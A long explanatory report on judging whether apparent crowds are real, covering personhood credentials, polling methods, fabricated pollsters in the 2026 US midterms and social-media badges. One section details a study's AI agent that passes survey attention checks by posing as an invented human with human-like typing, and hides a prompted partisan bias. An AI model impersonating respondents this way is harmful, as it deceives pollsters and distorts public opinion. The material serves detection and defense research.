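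Personhood credentials would stop the owner from creating wallets for free. But if credentials are for sale at a fixed price, they become another, much higher fee per wallet. A fee can't limit the supply, but an issuer can help limit it by making its credentials hard to sell or lend.

Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, add time to the calculation by asking what it costs to act as *s* participants for *T* periods. If attackers can buy something once, move it between identities and reuse it, the cost grows more slowly than *s* × *T*. If every period requires a fresh, non-transferable contribution from each person, the cost grows at least in proportion to *s* × *T*. Maleki and colleagues put World ID in the second group, but only to the extent that people can't resell or share a World ID or have automated agents do the work.

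An attacker who bought 200,000 World IDs for $6 million could use them on ten petitions, at $600,000 per petition, as long as the sellers didn't reset them. If every petition required a live face check and each holder charged $5 to appear, ten petitions would cost $10 million. This defense has limits, since Idena's operators paid for fresh human work every round and still made money. A credential that pays its holder nothing would at least force attackers to spend their own money.

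An AI with money can hire real people, and no personhood check will exclude them. Each counts once, can look into the camera and sign for themselves, and may well be a citizen of the right country. Hiring 200,000 of them at $20 each would cost $4 million, slightly less than the broadband campaign. The headcount would be accurate but would provide little evidence of what those people wanted.

Some voting methods make such purchases riskier for the buyer. On the bridge petition, Ana can find her nullifier on the public list, so she can prove to a buyer that she signed. In a secret ballot that gives voters no way to prove their choice, she could take the money and vote as she liked. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that this secrecy doesn't help if an operator holds her key and casts her vote.

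Paid supporters can also reveal that they were paid. The firms behind the FCC comments avoided this risk by never asking most of the people they named, but a buyer of 200,000 signatures has to make 200,000 offers, and one may reach a journalist. A recorded offer would prove that somebody was buying support, but not how many people had accepted. Those who signed for free would still deserve to be counted.

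## Polling people who are known to exist

Petitions and open online polls count whoever responds, including people paid to do so. A pollster can instead choose at random whom to ask. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, define a probability sample as one in which everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and note that such a sample of 1,500 people can represent 340 million.

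The precision depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the country. If a share *p* of *n* people say yes, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people. Suppose the campaign for an AI-run ministry claims the support of 60% of citizens, and 350 of 1,000 randomly chosen citizens say they support it. The true figure is then probably between 32% and 38%. The campaign may have millions of signatures, but it doesn't have a majority.

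The same poll can test the smaller claim of two million supporters in a country of fifty million. That is 4%, so about 40 of the 1,000 respondents should say yes, and a result of 40 would put the total between 1.4 and 2.6 million. If the campaign consists of 40,000 enthusiasts with fifty accounts each, the poll will find about one of them. This test is more vulnerable to error, because 20 careless or dishonest answers would look like a million supporters.

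These calculations assume that the people who answer are real, resemble the people who don't, and give their own honest opinions. Many online polls don't meet the first assumption.

### Who answers online polls

Most cheap online polls use an opt-in panel, made up of people who signed themselves up to take surveys, usually for small payments. A probability panel instead consists of people the pollster picked at random from a list of real addresses or people. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) describes how "bogus respondents" have flooded opt-in samples. These respondents rush through as many surveys as possible for the money and tend to answer yes whatever the question.

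In December 2023 an opt-in poll by The Economist and YouGov suggested that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. The finding made international news, but it was almost certainly wrong, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024). The same habit of saying yes regardless of the question helps a campaign with a fabricated crowd if the poll asks, "Do you support the plan?" The pollster can check for this by asking half the sample whether they oppose the plan instead. If most people say yes to both versions, neither result is good evidence of what they think.

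### An AI that takes surveys

Careless people at least leave traces. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested whether an AI could avoid leaving any. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a "synthetic respondent" that works as follows:

1. The software invents a person, drawing age, race, education, income, state and party at random in roughly the proportions of the US population.
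2. It reads the survey page, transcribes any audio and describes any pictures.
3. A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests, picks an answer that suits the invented person and fits the earlier answers.
4. The software enters the answer at a human pace, with mouse movements, typing errors and corrections.

Westwood used the same prompt of about 500 words for every survey and ran 43,800 evaluations across 139 questions. Of those evaluations, 6,000 were attention checks, which are meant to catch people who aren't reading. The AI failed ten of them, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon, and it nearly always declined when a question asked for something that most people can't do, such as reciting the Constitution. However, it knew more state capitals than a typical American does.

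After one extra sentence was added to its instructions to make it favor the Republicans, the AI respondent chose their 2028 presidential candidate 97% of the time, up from 38%, but it reported about the same party affiliations as before. A pollster who checked only the sample's mix of Democrats and Republicans would not have noticed the change. Each completed survey cost about five cents.

Westwood then examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with about 1,600 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 fake responses would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

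The arithmetic is simple. If a share *p* of *n* real respondents back one side, and *k* fakes all join it, that side takes the lead when

*k* > *n*(1 − 2*p*).

If 1,000 respondents split 510 to 490, the number of fake responses for the losing side, *k*, must be more than 20 to reverse the result. Adding 21 costs about a dollar and changes the count to 511 to 510.

But an evenly divided public could easily produce a 510 to 490 lead by chance, so the fakes change which side appears to be ahead more than they change the evidence about public opinion. By Westwood's calculation, pushing the false lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fakes. A poll that exposes a fabricated majority is even harder to overturn. If real support is 35%, an attacker must add 301 fakes to 1,000 real respondents to show a majority, and those fakes would make up 23% of all the responses.

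### How many fakes get in

Whether an attacker can reach 23% is partly what Westwood's critics dispute. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that the threat is overstated because Westwood conflated three different things:

- people who use a chatbot to help with their answers;
- an AI agent that completes a survey after somebody gives it the link;
- an AI agent that keeps an account on a panel, waits for invitations and escapes detection over many surveys.

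Westwood demonstrated the second. The third is much harder, because a well-run panel tracks its members' devices and past answers. If a panel has 100,000 real members and the pollster invites a random selection, an attacker needs about 2,100 accounts, each with a believable history, to get 21 fakes alongside 1,000 real respondents, and about 30,000 to get 301. A survey with an open link on social media has no such protection.

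Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the code. Westwood withheld only the scripts that submit the answers and published the code that generates them. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey takers, and another used to advise the company.

Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, which found very few AI agents in practice. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the researchers flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from a thirteenth, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). The study's abstract instead gives the count as 13 samples from ten platforms. Two of the authors are Prolific employees and a third is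 a former adviser. The others are academics who said the company hadn't paid them.

In trials, Prolific's detection tool flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined to join the study, pointed out that outsiders can't check these claims because Prolific hasn't given them the tool. The flagged MTurk responses were also worse than a chatbot's, so they probably came from old-fashioned scripts.

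Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but AI agents often did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Some of those failures would have come from real people, such as those who pasted in text from elsewhere.

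The audit also suggests that Westwood's method is easier to detect than it first seemed. Agents with a strengthened version of Westwood's prompt failed every time they worked alone. Only one agent always avoided detection, and its designer knew all the tests in advance. That agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

Zhang and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would make money this way, but somebody who wants to fake a majority doesn't need to. At $6.23 each, 301 responses would cost less than $1,900. Such an attacker's main obstacles are getting the accounts and finding out what the tests are. Pollsters can make the tests harder to find out by changing them often.

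In January 2026, Westwood told Mother Jones that at least 4% of responses in a later experiment on a major platform were not human. At that rate, a poll with 1,000 responses would include 40 fakes, which could change who leads in a close race but are far too few to turn 35% support into a majority.

For now, people probably commit more survey fraud than AI does. Leib Litman, a cofounder of the survey company CloudResearch, studied MTurk accounts that others might have mistaken for bots. When his team showed the account holders pictures of objects with different names in American and Indian English, 96% gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for eggplant. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* adds that Litman found people buying and selling MTurk worker numbers on Facebook, and even a perfect bot test would let all of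 these people through because they are human.

### Why it matters that nobody can volunteer

A pollster who picks the respondents doesn't have to catch every cheat, because few cheats are invited. Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, starts with a list of all US home addresses and sends letters to a random sample of them. Nobody can sign up on their own. NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, describes a further safeguard in *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026): giving each person a unique PIN to enter the survey.

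Courtney Kennedy, who oversees Pew's methods, compares what a cheat could earn from opt-in surveys and from Pew's panel. Five bot accounts that each took 200 opt-in surveys a day, at $1 per survey, would bring in $30,000 a month. A Pew panelist has only one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and gets about $11 per survey, so a cheat would make about $22 a month.

Random selection also limits the influence of political attackers who hire real people. Suppose an attacker has hired 200,000 people in a country of 50 million. All of them could join an opt-in poll, and they would pass every test of whether they were human. But they make up only 0.4% of the population, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about four of them, and the chance of it including ten or more is below 1%.

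Low response rates weaken this protection. If only a tenth of ordinary citizens reply to the pollster but all the hired people do, about 39 of every 1,000 respondents will be hired. That could reverse a close result but would be far too few to fake a large majority.

Response rates are low and have been falling. Druckman and colleagues report that the rate for the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, fell from 75% in 1976 to 45% in 2024. Response rates for telephone polls average under 10%. Low response rates distort results when the people who refuse think differently from the people who answer, as they sometimes do. The American National Election Studies, a leading academic survey, missed the 2024 presidential vote by about 5.7 points, and opt-in polls generally did as well or better. Trump supporters seem to have been less willing to take part in probability surveys.

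A campaign could use this to dismiss an unwelcome poll. If the poll finds 35% support, the campaign may say that the true figure is 60% and that its supporters refuse to talk to pollsters. That would require supporters to be little more than a third as likely to answer as everyone else. This gap is much larger than pollsters usually have to explain, but it isn't impossible in a movement that regards them as enemies. The pollster could try harder to reach a random sample of those who refused.

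### Choosing a method

| Method | Cost | Speed | Who is missing | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection from addresses | High | Days with an existing panel, much longer to recruit one | People without a fixed address, and those who ignore the letters | Find the people selected and pay or threaten them |
| Opt-in poll matched to a voter file | Low | Days | People who aren't registered or won't give a name | Sign up under real voters' names |
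| Identity-verified opt-in panel | Low to moderate | Days | People who won't volunteer or hand over personal details | Buy or rent verified accounts, or let AI write the answers |
| Telephone calls to random numbers | Moderate to high | Days | People who don't pick up, usually the great majority | Coach supporters in case they get a call |
| Random selection with visits in person | Highest | Weeks or months | People who refuse, and places interviewers can't reach | Bribe interviewers, or threaten people in their homes |

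Matching respondents' names to a voter file made an opt-in poll less accurate, because it removed valid respondents. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, compared matching with trap questions and a commercial screening system, using 11,114 people whom Pew had surveyed over six days in November 2024. Honest people fail the match if they are unregistered or refuse to give a name. A cheat with a stolen mailing list may still pass, as the forgers of the FCC comments would have.

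Verasight, which runs an identity-verified panel, describes its own checks in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). Members need a US mobile number from a paid carrier and personal details that match public records. The company also checks their location and limits how many surveys they take. These checks should make it much more expensive to create 2,100 fake accounts. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' audit, 8.6% of Verasight's 105 respondents failed at least one AI test, a significantly higher rate than among people tested in person.

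An identity check shows who owns an account but not who writes the answers. Prolific advertises its participants as ID-checked humans, but in a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants from Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question.

Pollsters could also make respondents prove on camera that they are human. But people who distrust institutions might then drop out, as the political scientist Yamil Velez warns in Mint's *AIs could turn opinion polls into gibberish*, and a poll without them would be skewed.

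Dutwin (2026) writes in *The Fraud Problem Reshaping Survey Research* that even a careful company may look outside its verified panel when it needs many members of a small group. Dutwin argues that cleaning the data afterwards can't fully solve the problem if the pollster didn't know who the respondents were beforehand. Dutwin runs a probability panel for NORC and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, as Prolific and Verasight have in theirs.

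Interviews in people's homes almost rule out AI respondents, so Westwood sees a continuing use for such interviews, as do Druckman and colleagues. AI can hold a phone conversation, but it would have to be answering the number that the pollster happened to call.

The right kind of poll depends on the claim. Kennedy accepts that opt-in and probability polls may give similar results when they measure what all adults think about, say, a president. A good opt-in poll may therefore be enough to show within days that a claimed 60% is far from the truth. But testing whether 4% of citizens back something requires random selection, because opt-in polls are least reliable on rare views.

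### Polls that interview nobody

Fake respondents deceive the pollster, but in "silicon sampling" the pollster knowingly asks a language model to answer in place of the public. A company might tell the model to answer as a 50-year-old white man from Oregon, then as a 25-year-old Black woman from Texas, and report the answers as percentages.

Polls that use AI-simulated answers are fast and cheap, and may be useful for trying out questions. James Bisbee, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, found that simulated answers could match the average opinions of Democrats and Republicans but not the full range of views within each party. Kennedy says AI estimates also tend to stereotype groups, represent Republicans less well than Democrats and understate disagreement.

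A simulated poll is especially unsuitable for checking whether a sudden crowd reflects public opinion, because the model predicts opinions from older data that may not cover last week's events. Simulating 100,000 people instead of 1,000 shrinks the calculated margin of error but adds no information about the public. If the poll is about support for an AI system, it might even use that system, or a closely related one, to estimate the system's own popularity.

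Anyone judging a poll should find out how many people the pollster interviewed and how the pollster found them. The pollster's answers may be false, since someone can invent a polling firm as well as its respondents. Even real respondents may be passing on an AI's opinions. *Who Answered This Survey?* calls this "delegated opinion" and describes it as a bigger long-term problem than outright fraud.

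### When people hide what they think

A well-drawn sample can still mislead if people are afraid to answer honestly. If the Shah's pollsters had asked a perfect random sample of Iranians about the new party, many would have praised it. Likewise, people who publicly side with an AI because they think it will win have a reason to tell a stranger at the door that they support it.

Respondents can answer more freely if nobody hears them. They can type their answers into a tablet or put an unsigned form in a sealed envelope. A pollster could also give each person selected a one-time anonymous credential, so that the answers arrive with nullifiers instead of names. An official might then learn who took part but not what they said, though this would reassure frightened people only if they believed it.

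A list experiment hides people's views even if somebody sees their answers. The pollster splits the sample at random into two groups. One group gets four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the other gets the same four plus "I support the AI-run ministry". Everyone says only how many are true of them. If the first group's average is 2.0 and the second's is 2.4, about 40% support the ministry. Someone for whom all five statements are true would still reveal their support by answering "five", so the pollster should choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of one person.

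This secrecy makes the estimate much less precise. If people's totals typically differ from the average by about one, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 points. Cutting that to 3 points would take about 16,000 people. Careless answers also distort the result. People who pick a number at random will average 2.0 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one, which would be read as 50% support among them.

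The method is still precise enough to detect widespread pretense. If 70% of people openly say they support the ministry but the list experiment puts support at 40%, many of the 70% are probably hiding their real opinion, even allowing for a 12-point margin of error.

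## Checking the pollster: fabricated surveys in the 2026 US midterms

Random selection and secret answers don't help if the pollster interviews nobody and makes up the result. Two supposed polling firms, Median Strategies and Wedgewood Polls, did this during the campaign for the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. To gain credibility, they needed their polls accepted by poll trackers, websites that collect other firms' polls and usually average them. The main trackers excluded Median's polls, but several included Wedgewood's, largely because Wedgewood answered their questions.

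### Median Strategies

In August Median posted at least three invented polls, on the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin, the Nevada governor's race and the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Wisconsin poll put Francesca Hong 23 points ahead in the days before the vote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report*. Hong lost by less than a point. The Los Angeles poll gave Mayor Karen Bass a lead of about 12 points. The Associated Press reports that her campaign shared it as a sign of "gaining momentum" and that the California Post covered it.

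The New York Times, Real Clear Politics and FiftyPlusOne, a tracker founded by former staff of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight, left the polls out. Median hadn't disclosed who ran it. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, also asked where Median's Wisconsin voter list came from and which company had contacted part of the sample, but got no reply.

On August 17, about two weeks after it first appeared, Median admitted that it had made everything up and called the project a "social experiment". The admission came after a Los Angeles Times reporter asked to speak to its pollster. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) condemned the fabrication two days later. AAPOR (2026) pointed out that legitimate polls rest on responses from the public, which Median had invented.

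Radcliffe told AP that Median might have got onto her site if it had come up with plausible answers. Wedgewood, which had been publishing since June, got onto the site that way.

### How Wedgewood passed the checks

The Times listed 15 Wedgewood polls between June and October, and the forecaster Decision Desk HQ listed 17. The Times wrote in an editors' note that Wedgewood had answered its questions about who the pollsters were, how they drew, contacted and weighted their sample, and who paid for the work (Clement, 2026, *Another fraudulent pollster is out of business*).

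FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood similar questions. Wedgewood gave it two names, supposedly those of a Republican and a Democrat. FiftyPlusOne confirmed that one of them had worked for other pollsters, and it found nothing unusual in the firm's account of its methods. Zachary Donnini of VoteHub, another tracker, contacted Wedgewood's head pollster, who claimed to be a college student with some polling experience. Donnini, who had followed politics as a hobby in college, gave the pollster the benefit of the doubt, according to *Pollster Cited By NY Times, Other Outlets Admits It's Fake* (Stieber, 2026).

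Most of these questions tested whether Wedgewood could describe a poll, which anyone who has worked in polling can do. The work history was better evidence because it came from outside the firm, but it may also have been worthless. Talking Points Memo's *New Developments in the Expanding “Wedgewood” Polling Scandal!* reports that FiftyPlusOne had checked it with another polling firm, and infers that the firm was SoCal Strategies. Wedgewood's representatives had told Donnini that they used to work there. On October 22, after FiftyPlusOne and the Washington Post had sent SoCal questions, its website, Substack and X account disappeared. That doesn't prove that SoCal's polls were fake, but it does make SoCal a poor reference. Talking Points Memo also suspects that somebody was impersonating real people, in which case a name could pass a check even though the real person had nothing to do with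 Wedgewood.

Real Clear Politics kept Wedgewood out with much cruder tests. The firm had no track record, staff list or social media history, and its website looked like a placeholder.

### What FiftyPlusOne found in the raw data

Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, describe how FiftyPlusOne worked out that Wedgewood's polls were fake. The site had received tips about Wedgewood before, but one in October came with evidence. It was also suspicious that on October 14, hours after a prominent forecaster moved Mississippi's Senate race from "safe" to "likely" Republican, Wedgewood released a poll with the Republican, Cindy Hyde-Smith, only four points ahead of the Democrat, Scott Colom.

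FiftyPlusOne asked for the respondent-level data, a file with one row per interview, and Wedgewood sent one. Wedgewood said the interviews came from Pollfish, a company that recruits survey takers through apps and websites.

Wedgewood's sample was suspiciously well balanced. Cheap online samples usually contain too many people from some groups and too few from others. Pollsters correct this by giving some answers more weight, which makes the results less precise. The design effect measures this loss, and dividing the number of interviews by it gives the size of an equally precise unweighted sample. The Cooperative Election Study, a large academic survey, had a design effect of 2.4 among confirmed voters in 2024, so 600 such interviews would be as precise as about 250 unweighted ones. Wedgewood's design effect was 1.18, so its equivalent would be about 508. Wedgewood also claimed not to have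 used quotas, the obvious way to get such a balanced sample.

FiftyPlusOne then paid Pollfish $900 for 600 interviews in Mississippi, using Wedgewood's questionnaire. Its unweighted sample was 48% white and 48% Black. Wedgewood's was 67% white and 31% Black, much closer to the roughly 60% and 37% that FiftyPlusOne estimated for the state.

A lucky sample could explain the balance, but two columns of identification numbers were much harder to explain:

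- Pollfish gives each survey taker an ID, and about half of the IDs in FiftyPlusOne's file began with a hyphen. None of Wedgewood's did. If half of all IDs have a hyphen, the chance that even 20 people picked at random all lack one is about one in a million.
- Pollfish also numbers each interview, apparently in one sequence across all its surveys, so later interviews have higher numbers. In Wedgewood's file, the numbers had no connection with the times at which people supposedly finished.

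Pollfish confirmed how both columns should behave, and a file from another of its customers matched FiftyPlusOne's.

On October 20 FiftyPlusOne asked Wedgewood for comment and gave it until midnight. That evening Wedgewood posted a confession, saying that all its polls except one in Nebraska were fake and that it had wanted to expose poor vetting. Cooper Burton of FiftyPlusOne called this an attempt to save face, in a post quoted by PJ Media (2026). The timing supports his view, and so do the donations Wedgewood had collected for polls. Nobody has established the real motive, though commentators have suggested politics and betting.

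Betting is at least a plausible motive, because even Median's cruder fake seems to have moved a market slightly. On the betting site Kalshi, the price of a contract on Bass winning rose from about 63 cents to 65 within fifteen minutes of Median's post. Median denied that anyone involved had placed bets.

### What the fake polls changed

Removing Wedgewood's polls hardly moved the averages. Nate Silver, who runs a forecasting site, found that the polls had been about one point more favorable to Democrats than the consensus. The largest change was in Michigan's Senate race, according to The Western Journal's *Polling Group Trusted by Mainstream Outlets Admits Its Polls Were Fake* (2026). Democrat Abdul El-Sayed's lead fell from 3.6 points to 3.0, partly because Silver added a genuine new poll at the same time. Blaze News' *'DON'T TRUST THE POLLS'* (2026) reports that The Economist cut the Democrats'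 chance of winning Mississippi from 7.1% to 5.5%. Decision Desk HQ's projected seat totals and odds of controlling Congress did not change.

One bad poll has little effect on an average that includes enough good ones. If nine polls put a candidate 0.4 points ahead and a fake one shows a 5-point lead, the average rises by less than half a point. But if the fake is the only poll, readers see the full 5 points. Silver noted that Wedgewood had released polls in several races with little or no other public polling, according to Townhall's *Another Firm Has Been Busted for Peddling Fake Polls* (2026). As far as Silver could tell, Wedgewood was the first firm to publish a poll on Troy Jackson against Senator Susan Collins in Maine. That poll put Jackson 5 points ahead.

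Readers can also learn little from the October corrections about what people did in June and July. On June 29 Wedgewood published a poll of the Democratic Senate primary in Michigan that gave Mallory McMorrow 9%, against 46% for El-Sayed and 39% for Haley Stevens. McMorrow suspended her campaign six days later. She says that the poll contradicted her campaign's own polling, that donations dried up and volunteers despaired, and that reporters kept calling to ask whether she would quit. Ynetnews reported that, according to a strategist who ran a political action committee supporting her, several donors cited the poll when they withdrew their money.

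This is Granovetter's threshold model in reverse, with people leaving because others seem to have left. But other polls also showed McMorrow behind, and her side was already being outspent by about $80 million. The poll may have ended a campaign that could have continued, or it may only have ended it a few weeks early. Business Standard's *Fake poll on US midterm elections spooks media houses, politicians* says that Wedgewood "forced" her out, which goes beyond the evidence. The exposure came 113 days after the poll and 77 days after the primary, too late to help her.

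In Mississippi, Colom's campaign cited the October poll as a sign of momentum. The main spending group for Senate Democrats planned to spend $1.2 million on the race after polls showed a single-digit gap, but The Western Journal's *How Is This Legal?* notes that two other pollsters had also found a single-digit gap. There is no evidence that the fake poll led to the planned spending.

Colom then won. He was just over 8,000 votes ahead with 99% of ballots counted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mississippi saw a spike in 'inactive' voters for the midterms* (2026). The Economist had lowered its estimate of his chances by removing an invented poll, but it was still right to remove it, because a made-up number can be close to the result by luck or by copying other polls. In June the lead Wedgewood reported in Louisiana's Republican Senate runoff was about 18 points off, but genuine pollsters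 sometimes miss badly too. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether anyone did the interviews. FiftyPlusOne accepts inaccurate pollsters, since its model can adjust for them, but requires them to show that they are real.

The scandal also gave people an excuse to dismiss real polls. According to UA.News' *Wedgewood Polls admits fabricating US polling data* (2026), researchers at the University of Washington traced the story as it spread from polling specialists to political commentators and party accounts. Some posts used the story to attack polling in general, including polls that showed Democrats were competitive. The head of the Federal Communications Commission warned broadcasters about airing fake polls.

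### A checklist for unfamiliar pollsters

A tracker, a newsroom or a ministry can apply five checks before it relies on a new firm's numbers.

| Check | Median | Wedgewood | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm named staff through contact details found independently, then meet them or hold a video call | Would have failed, since it named nobody | Might have failed | An impersonator, or a real pollster willing to lie |
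| Ask the sample supplier whether the survey took place | Would have failed | Would probably have failed on Mississippi | A real survey with altered answers |
| Get respondent-level data before listing the poll | Would probably have failed, since it ignored simpler questions | Would have failed once someone had a genuine file for comparison | AI-written data modeled on a genuine file |
| Repeat the poll | Would probably have failed in Wisconsin | Would often have passed on the results alone | An invented result close to the truth |
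| Wait three months before listing a new firm | Would have kept it out | Would have kept it out only until September | A forger who starts early |

The supplier's confirmation is probably the most valuable check, because it depends on records that the forger doesn't control. The checker should contact the supplier directly, since a forger can fake a convincing email from Pollfish. Better still, the pollster can authorize the supplier to send its copy of the data to the checker.

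That copy would also expose a firm that interviews real people and then changes their answers. In August, The Public Sentiment Institute admitted doing this in a poll of Florida's Republican primary for governor. It had moved some of Jay Collins's supporters to James Fishback because it didn't believe Collins could be doing so well. Public records showed that Fishback's campaign had paid the firm $1,575 in June. FiftyPlusOne permanently banned the firm, which blamed a suspected problem with its own text-message panel. A pollster that recruits its own respondents may have no outside supplier to ask, in which case a checker would have to call some of the respondents back.

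Respondent-level data is weaker evidence than it used to be, because AI can now write a plausible file in minutes. Wedgewood made its mistakes in two columns that it may not have understood, and the next forger can learn how to avoid them from FiftyPlusOne's report. A forger can also get a genuine file for as little as $900, and an AI could use it to reproduce the hyphens, put the interview numbers in order and make the sample as lopsided as a real one. Requesting the data is still worthwhile if the checker can compare it with the supplier's records.

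Professional-looking paperwork has never been much protection against fabricated polls. In 2010 the blog Daily Kos said the firm Research 2000 had supplied it with fraudulent polls. According to the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies, each poll came with a full press release, a methodology section and a sample questionnaire.

Repeating a poll exposes a fabrication only when the fake result is far from the real one. In a close two-way race, chance alone can make the leads in two polls of 600 people differ by about 11 points. Median's 23-point lead for Hong would have stood out, but a fake lead only a point away from the consensus would not. FiftyPlusOne paid for its own Mississippi poll to see what a genuine Pollfish file looked like, not to find out who was ahead.

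A three-month wait would have kept the June 29 poll off the trackers but not off social media, where donors and reporters could still have seen it. Waiting does more good if the tracker uses the time for the other checks.

These rules also put a burden on honest newcomers. Clement found that Wedgewood and other firms that didn't name staff on their websites had produced 14% of the polls the Times tracked on Congress and competitive Senate races. One of them, Quantus Insights, posted the names and photos of five people within about a week after Clement raised the issue, so naming staff is easy for a real firm. Paying to repeat every poll would be much harder to justify. Donnini expects the next well-meaning college student to find it harder to break into polling, and Silver compares overly strict vetting to airport security after September 11, which wastes the time of many innocent people.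 A tracker could reasonably ask every new firm for names, a video call and confirmation from its supplier, and save the expensive checks for a firm that has published the only poll in a race.

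## Reading authenticity signals on social platforms

Few people who come across a crowd online look for a poll about it. They see a post with 10,000 likes, and perhaps some badges and other details the platform shows about the accounts. These signals are free and instant, but each proves less than many readers assume.

| Signal | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paid badge | Somebody paid | Who runs the account, and how many others they run |
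| Identity-checked badge | Somebody showed an identity document | Who writes the posts, and whether the person has other accounts |
| Verified-human mark | Somebody linked a personhood credential to the account | Who that person is, and who uses the account now |
| Account-origin label | Where the account seems to connect from | The operator's nationality, and the true location if they hide it |
| Account age | When somebody opened the account | Whether the same person still controls it |
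| Public takedown report | The platform found and removed a network of accounts | How many networks it missed |

### The blue checkmark on X

Twitter introduced the blue checkmark in 2009 so that people could tell celebrities from impostors. Well-known people had to apply and prove who they were. In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter (now X) started selling the badge for $7.99 a month. Impostors bought it at once. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes one who announced free insulin in the name of the drugmaker Eli Lilly. Twitter stopped selling the badge for a month, then resumed with extra requirements, including a confirmed phone number but not an identity document.

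In December 2025 the EU fined X €120 million, partly because of its "verified" badge. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) found that X had misled users by keeping the badge's design and the word "verified" after dropping Twitter's verification checks. The Commission didn't publish the decision, but a US congressional committee released it in January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

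The Commission calculated from X's staffing figures that reviewers spent at most 53 to 79 seconds on the average application. It concluded that a badge meant only that the account had a phone number and a credit card and that X hadn't caught it impersonating anyone. A person with a phone and a card can run fifty accounts or let software run the account, but X's risk assessment described the checkmark as a sign "that a real human operates an account".

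An industry expert told the Commission that an $8 fee may deter some spammers but is trivial for a government that wants to influence an election. At X's 2022 price, badges for 10,000 fake accounts would cost about $80,000 a month, plus the cost of phone numbers. X also ranks subscribers' replies higher, so the fake accounts would get more attention.

Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 US adults in January 2023, and more than half wrongly thought X's blue check still required proof of identity. X argued that the press had covered the change to the badge so widely that the average user understood it. It also objected that the survey was small, limited to the US and done too soon after the change. These objections to the survey are fair, but X admitted it had done no research of its own on how users understood the badge.

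Polish regulator UKE's *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) notes that EU law doesn't require platforms to verify users, but forbids them to falsely suggest that they have. In the European Economic Area, X now calls badge holders "Premium" instead of "verified", a change its help page describes as "business as usual". The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026) reports that X's appeal against the fine continues. In *Renting credibility*, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) argue for European consumer groups that X should also change how its algorithm treats the badge. For anyone judging a crowd, how X ranks badge holders probably matters more than what it calls them, because the ranking lets a small group of paying accounts fill the top of a discussion.

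### Identity checks on other platforms

Meta also sells badges for Facebook and Instagram, but in 2024 it required buyers to show a government photo ID, according to the European Commission. LinkedIn introduced checks of identity documents and work email addresses in 2023. X offers an optional identity check. Reddit has traditionally let people stay pseudonymous, so its readers have had to rely more on an account's age and history.

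A document check is much better evidence that a real person opened the account than a payment is, but it helps with a headcount only if the platform also rejects reused documents.

Since April 2025, Bluesky has let "trusted verifiers" such as the New York Times give badges to people they know, such as their own journalists. *Onions in the ATmosphere* (2026) counted 7,835 verified accounts among about 45 million. Bluesky had verified 85% of them, and most of the other 19 verifiers were news organizations. The badges help readers find the real journalist, but a crowd of 10,000 randomly chosen users would on average include fewer than two with badges.

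### Where an account connects from

In November 2025 X added an "About this account" panel to profiles. It shows details including the country or region where an account is based, its username changes and how it connects to X, for instance through a particular country's app store, according to Indicator's *What investigators need to know about X's new "About this account" feature*. Outlook Business' *X Rolls Out 'About this account' Feature* reports that X infers the location from where the user often connects and exempts government accounts.

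Users soon found that X placed an account called @American in Pakistan and several fan accounts of the Trump family overseas. They also accused real people of running fake accounts. Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025) describes a man whom the Israeli government seems to have included among "fake 'Gazan' accounts". X had marked his account as connected through the UK app store. He posted a video of himself in front of tents and explained that he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, to study in London. Three NBC journalists found that X had placed them in places they had recently visited.

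X said an update would make the labels about 99% accurate. Even that would leave many false accusations. If 2% of 10,000 accounts that claim to be American were really elsewhere, X would correctly place 198 abroad and wrongly place 98 abroad, so about a third of the apparent impostors would be genuine.

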